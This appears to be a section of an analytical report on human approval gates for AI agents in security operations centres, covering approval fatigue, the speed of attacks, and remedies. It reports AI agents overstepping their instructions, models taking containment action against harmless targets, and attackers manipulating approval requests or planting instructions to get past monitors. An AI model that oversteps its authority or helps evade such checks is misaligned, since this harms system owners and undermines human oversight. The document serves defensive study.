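Wiping a disk is the most destructive of the five actions but the easiest to put behind a gate, because once someone has isolated the laptop, waiting until morning to wipe it does almost no harm. A mistaken wipe can destroy both the owner's work and the evidence of what the intruder did. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a scoring guide for agents that clean up after an attack. Under that guide, wiping part of a disk to stop a spreading infection is acceptable only if the agent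 shows that this was necessary and proportionate.

### Timeouts, emergencies and a second approver

An approval gate needs a rule, set in advance, for what happens when an approver is unavailable. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that an agent stop and hand over to a person by default when it is uncertain. That default is right when the proposed action is wiping a disk, but stopping is also dangerous when an intruder is on the domain controller.

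If the action goes ahead when time runs out, the gate only delays it, and an intruder who has tricked the agent could choose an hour when nobody is likely to answer. Taking a smaller, reversible step is usually better. Sophos's regional head of security told PCQuest that the company can stop a suspicious process from spreading, or prevent a user from opening new sessions, before it finishes investigating. These steps can still disrupt legitimate work, but they make it less harmful to wait for the larger decision.

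An emergency override lets a named person act without the usual approval. The agent should not be able to use it, and each use should expire quickly, alert a manager and lead to a review the next day. Overrides also attract attackers. In one simulated attack in Canale's study, an insider uses emergency access when there is no emergency. In another, a request that needs several people's approval gets it within seconds. A SOC should therefore treat unusual approvals as possible signs of an attack.

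A second approver helps only if they catch mistakes the first one misses. In the domain controller example, two people who each catch half of the wrong actions would together catch 75% if their errors were independent. The second person would prevent another £30,000 of expected harm, while the extra 15-minute wait would cost about £10,000. If both read the same misleading summary and miss the same things, the company would spend that £10,000 without preventing any more harm. One way to make the two reviews differ is to have the analyst judge the evidence and the service's manager judge the effect of an outage, which they can do at the same time.

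### What guidance, law and products require

Official guidance supports the principle but leaves organisations to decide most of the details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. They recommend requiring both agreement among several agents and human approval for high-stakes actions, but only agreement among agents for moderate ones. However, they also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would stop an agent from even proposing to isolate a domain controller.

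OWASP, a software security non-profit, released its top ten risks for AI agents in December 2025 (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). One of them is that people trust agents too much. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido, lists the remedies as mandatory confirmation of sensitive actions, logs that nobody can alter, clear signs of risk and no persuasive language.

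NIST, the American standards agency, lists two-person approval as an optional control in its general security catalogue, SP 800-53. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvers where safety depends on an immediate response. In 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI systems, including agents.

Suppliers sometimes also cite the European Union's AI Act. D3 Security's *The Most Dangerous Answer in the SOC Is a Confident One* refers to Article 14, on human oversight, when describing how the company's product records each investigation. But Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The nearest high-risk category is safety components of critical infrastructure, and the Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An ordinary triage agent therefore probably falls outside Article 14, even at a power company.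 An agent might be high-risk, however, if an employer also used it to evaluate staff behaviour.

Where Article 14 applies, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand, override and stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias. The article does not require them to approve every action, and it requires confirmation by two people only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face.

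Suppliers and researchers agree about the extremes but not about isolating a single computer:

| Product or design | Acts without approval | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| e2e-assure | Enrichment and, usually, isolating one workstation | Isolating a domain controller, disabling a privileged account |
| *Approval Fatigue Is Quietly Breaking Your AI SOC* (Secure.com) | Lookups and enrichment | Isolating any machine, changing settings |
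| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Reading logs, ending sessions, quarantining a mailbox | Disconnecting a machine, shutting down part of a network |

Secure.com's approach also blocks mass deletion, so a tired analyst cannot approve it by mistake. Vallabhaneni and colleagues are inconsistent, because their table of controls requires approval for any change of settings, which seems to include quarantining a mailbox. None of the three publishes evidence that its dividing line works better than another.

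According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most general-purpose agents ask for approval of single commands or calls. Claude Code, a coding agent, asks before each command it runs on the user's computer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a sealed-off area and asks only before reaching outside it. A triage agent could analyse a suspicious file in such an area, but containing a threat always affects live systems, so that step would still need an approval gate.

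## Whether gates still work when requests pile up

An approval gate stops a wrong action only if someone reads the request properly. The readers are usually the analysts who also investigate escalations, so an increase in either task leaves less time for the other. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with little checking because there are many and most are correct.

In an invented example, an agent sends one analyst 200 requests in a 7.5-hour shift, and two of them are wrong. A proper check takes ten minutes and catches 90% of wrong actions. Checking every request would take about 33 hours, so how well the gate works depends largely on what the analyst does instead.

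| What the analyst does | Hours needed | Wrong actions that go ahead in 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every request properly | 33 | 20 |
| Spends about two minutes on each and catches half of the wrong ones | 7.5 | 100 |
| Checks 45 properly and approves the rest unread | 7.5 | 160 |
| Approves everything unread | Almost none | 200 |

Only the last three are possible for one person, and two of those take the whole shift. In the invented centre, losing one analyst for the shift would leave three for the escalations instead of four. They could investigate about 67 escalations a day instead of 90 and, picking at random, would find roughly three real attacks instead of four. The £10 cost of a review in the previous section's gating rule covers staff time but not the attacks that the team then misses. The loss is smaller if the analyst who investigates an escalation also judges the action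 proposed for it, because they can use the same reading of the evidence for both.

### What people do at approval prompts

The most detailed figures come from programmers using Claude Code, which used to ask them to approve most commands by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

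To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, while those who had already seen 50 or more prompts rejected it about 5% of the time. At those rates, between 166 and 190 of the 200 wrong actions in the example above would go ahead.

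The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Mistakes also mattered little to the testers, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. An analyst who might shut down a hospital's server would presumably take more care. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells an agent that is more useful when it runs without interruption.

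Users can also switch a gate off. Almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands skip the prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode with no prompts. A SOC can prevent this by barring the people who answer requests from changing the rules, though they will then have to answer every request.

People approve some kinds of agent request more readily than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully because they are larger decisions and come up less often. They may also reject plans for reasons of taste rather than safety.

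### Why a high approval rate proves little

An approval rate has the same weakness as the rate at which analysts overrule an agent, because it depends on how many requests deserve rejection. In the example of 200 requests, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% and a careless one 100%. If wrong requests turn up at random at that rate, about one shift in seven will contain none, and in those shifts the perfect reviewer will also approve everything. Anthropic says most of Claude Code's prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

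Hospitals have studied a similar problem for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of a wrong dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can override the warning, which lets the order go ahead, much like approving a request. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a literature review that has not yet been peer reviewed, estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, so clinicians with similar override rates can differ widely in how carefully they judge the warnings.

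Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, give the clearest example. They reviewed 382 drug alerts from an emergency department in Seoul against the patients' records. Doctors had overridden 92.9% of the alerts. Only 28 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, and doctors wrongly overrode 15 of those. If they had heeded all 28 and overridden the rest, their override rate would have been 92.7%, almost the same.

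The reviewers judged 92% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but more than half of the relevant warnings failed, so the study could be used to defend or criticise these doctors. The alerts were weaker than an approval gate because they appeared on screen without holding up the order. Park and colleagues chose 20 types of alert that doctors often overrode. Their reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and even less about which responses were right.

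Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note that the criteria for identifying alert fatigue are poorly defined. To judge whether a gate works, a centre has to know how many wrong requests people catch.

### The case for letting agents act

People who want agents to act without asking usually first cite the speed of attacks. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. In criminal intrusions in 2025, breakout time averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. An on-call manager who has to wake up, log in and read a request could easily take more than 29 minutes.

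ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes among its customers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026), it claims that defenders with AI agents contain threats in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours for manual response. Sophos (2026) and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, time other stages of an attack:

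| What the figure times | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First access to movement onto another system | 29 minutes (average) | CrowdStrike |
| First access to the server that manages accounts | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| First access to hand-off to a second criminal group | 22 seconds (median) | Kutscher |
| An intruder's time inside before detection | 3 days (median) | Sophos |
| The same, in Mandiant's investigations | 14 days (median) | Kutscher |

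Attackers who use AI agents may be faster still. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) quotes a CrowdStrike executive who says that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while human attackers issue dozens. In July 2026, an agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's honeypots, or decoy systems, in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. During a campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a security control blocked it, and 17 minutes later it had taken scrambled passwords from the domain controller.

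Advocates of autonomy also argue that waiting harms people. The Argentine attacker compromised at least 15 organisations and took medical records from at least one. If a healthy laptop is isolated by mistake, its user loses a morning and a technician can reconnect it, but nobody can take back a stolen medical record. Approvers are also hardest to find outside business hours, when 88% of ransomware runs, according to Sophos.

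*I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a Help Net Security article by a writer from Exaforce, which sells AI for SOCs, says that organisations have compared their alert queues with their staffing and concluded that waiting would leave more alerts uninvestigated. The writer recommends that teams approve each action at first, then let the AI act alone on the kinds of alert where it has a record of being right.

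The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers, responded slowly to a fast attack in September 2026. Intruders broke into its ticketing system and, according to the institute, AI agents carried out the rest. Columbus reports that detection took 19 minutes on average, the first response another 19 hours and containment nine more, so faster detection would have saved very little time. But the volunteers had to assemble in person, so a staffed SOC should respond much faster, and most of the delay was not spent waiting for an approval.

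The same is true of ReliaQuest's 16-hour figure, which is for response without automation. A team could let an agent investigate, prepare the containment step and ask for approval. If the approver answered in ten minutes, the whole process would take about 14 minutes.

The 22-second figure is also less alarming than it sounds. It is short because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), this division of labour appeared in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, and in one of them about 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything by hand. Long times before detection are not very reassuring either, because an intruder who goes unnoticed for 14 days may have stolen everything on the first day.

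No approval gate is fast enough for the 27-second breakout, but neither are most triage agents, since the multi-agent system in *CORTEX* took a median of 152 seconds to reach a verdict. Only built-in defences that act without an investigation are that fast. At more typical speeds, a 15-minute approval takes up half the time before an intruder leaves the first laptop, but only a small part of the 3.4 hours before the intruder reaches the domain controller, the server that manages accounts. That supports isolating ordinary laptops automatically and requiring approval for actions on the domain controller. The Argentine case suggests that AI is shortening the time it takes to reach the domain controller too.

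### The reply, and acting in two steps

In *AI in the SOC*, Rowe presents the opposing view of Dan Petrillo, an executive at the security company BlueVoyant. Petrillo argues that detection tools are noisy, that the facts needed to interpret an alert are scattered across several systems, and that somebody has to answer for the decision. He also says that missed attacks are still too damaging to let AI act without clear oversight. That is a good argument against letting an agent dismiss alerts, but a weaker one against letting it isolate a laptop, where the danger is a false alarm.

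Barnes's containment test supports the reply better, because all four models took containment action against harmless targets as well as the real threat. A faster agent with that fault would do the same damage sooner. A gate only partly solves this problem, because attackers can manipulate approval requests to make a harmful action look routine.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because an agent can take reversible steps immediately and ask for approval only for steps that nobody can undo. In the domain controller example, the agent could lock the administrator's account and isolate the laptop at once, and ask only before disconnecting the server.

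The immediate steps also make the gate cheaper. In the previous section's example, waiting 15 minutes for approval to isolate the domain controller had an expected cost of £20,000 if the agent was right. If the immediate steps remove three-quarters of that risk, £5,000 remains. If one proposal in ten is wrong, review then costs about £4,500 and prevents £12,000 of expected harm, so the gate is worthwhile. Without the immediate steps, the gate cost £18,010, which was more than the harm it prevented.

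The immediate steps cause problems of their own when the agent is wrong. In this case, an administrator cannot work until somebody lifts the lock. An analyst also has to review each step afterwards, so acting first postpones some of the work without removing it, but the analyst can do that review during the day and handle several cases together.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested some of the usual remedies much better than others. None of the results below comes from analysts answering approval requests in a working SOC.

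| Remedy | What the tests found | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer gates, with an automated check choosing the requests | The check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, people 13.6% | Paid coding testers |
| Reasons to doubt the AI when trust is high, and to believe it when trust is low | Inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% | Doctors and lay people |
| Asking for a person's view before showing the AI's | People still followed wrong advice | Doctors, and lay people choosing meals |
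| Hiding the AI's verdict altogether | People caught 83% of wrongly cleared emails, compared with 54% | Professional analysts |
| Planted test cases | They measured how many errors people catch, not whether planting improves it | Coding testers and professional analysts |
| Caps, grouping and sampling | Advice only | None |

The most direct evidence is for *fewer and better-chosen gates*. Claude Code's automated check immediately allows actions that cannot change anything and edits inside the project, which users can reverse. A separate AI model judges the rest. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

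If a check with those error rates screened the 200 requests, it would send only two or three to the analyst in a typical shift, and most of those would be wrong. The analyst could spend 20 minutes on each. Even if the analyst caught only 90% of the wrong ones, about 50 wrong actions would go ahead in 100 shifts, half as many as when the analyst spent two minutes on every request.

A SOC may not be able to copy this result. Anthropic designed the check to determine whether the user had authorised an action. The check is given only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's reasoning or the files the agent has read, so a persuasive excuse or a planted instruction cannot affect its decision. But whether to lock the payroll clerk's account depends on whether a thief is using it. The evidence for that is in the logs, so a SOC's check would have to read text that an intruder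 may have written.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but treated an earlier, vaguer instruction as permission. This would matter in a SOC, because an analyst who tells an agent to "deal with this laptop" has not asked it to wipe the disk. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Approval Fatigue Is Quietly Breaking Your AI SOC* recommends the same approach for security work. Its example of an analyst who approves a bad 39th request after 38 good ones is an illustration, not a finding. Hospitals often reduce alerts by filtering them by severity or by taking the patient's test results into account, but only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to patients.

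*A cap on escalations per shift* would keep the queue short enough for people to read, but it helps only if the agent ranks alerts well. If the invented centre capped its queue at 90 and picked the alerts at random, it would still find four attacks a day, the same number as when its analysts run out of time. An intruder could also fill the quota with decoys. The centre should therefore record the alerts the cap leaves out and be able to lift the cap during a major attack.

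A limit on rejected proposals may be more useful. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A SOC could suspend an agent's power to act after several rejections, since these suggest that its assessment of the situation is wrong.

*Grouping related alerts* turns many small decisions into a few larger ones. For example, an analyst could judge the evidence about the 3CX app once instead of separately for every computer that ran it. How programmers treat plans gives some reason to think people read a larger request more carefully. But one careless approval would then affect every computer in the group, so the analyst should still see exceptions, such as a machine that runs the phone system.

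Having an agent report its uncertainty protects analysts only if the reported uncertainty is higher when the agent is more likely to be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' tests, passing cases to people based on the model's confidence barely raised accuracy. The Exaforce writer suggests asking suppliers whether their system pauses or carries on when data is missing, which is a better question than whether it displays a confidence score. Designers can build in that kind of caution, as AIDA does by treating empty searches as gaps in the evidence, but each pause also sends another case to a person.

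*Asking for the analyst's view first* should make it harder to accept the AI's verdict without thinking. In both experiments that used this order, people still followed wrong advice. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so the order may have reduced the problem without eliminating it. The analyst also has to investigate every case from the beginning, which a team could have time to do only for the most serious requests.

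*Planted test cases* are the best way to measure a gate, because the centre knows the right answer. The planted request must never lead to a real action. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous command existed only in the text of the prompt. If an analyst gets one planted request per shift and has caught ten of them after 20 shifts, the true catch rate could still be anywhere between about 30% and 70%, so a centre would do better to pool results across the team. Planting might also improve vigilance by making wrong requests less rare, but that is a guess based on Sawyer and Hancock's results on rare attacks.

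*Sampling closed alerts* at random finds few of the attacks that an agent has dismissed when attacks are rare. In the invented centre, an analyst who rechecked 20 dismissed alerts a day would find one attack every two or three years. Choosing alerts with known warning signs should do better. In ALERT-BENCH, about 18% of the alerts that agents dismissed after finding no records came from attacks, compared with about 9% of the other dismissed alerts. But even finding twice as many attacks would be too few to estimate how many the invented centre's agent is closing. Planting test attacks would give that estimate much sooner.
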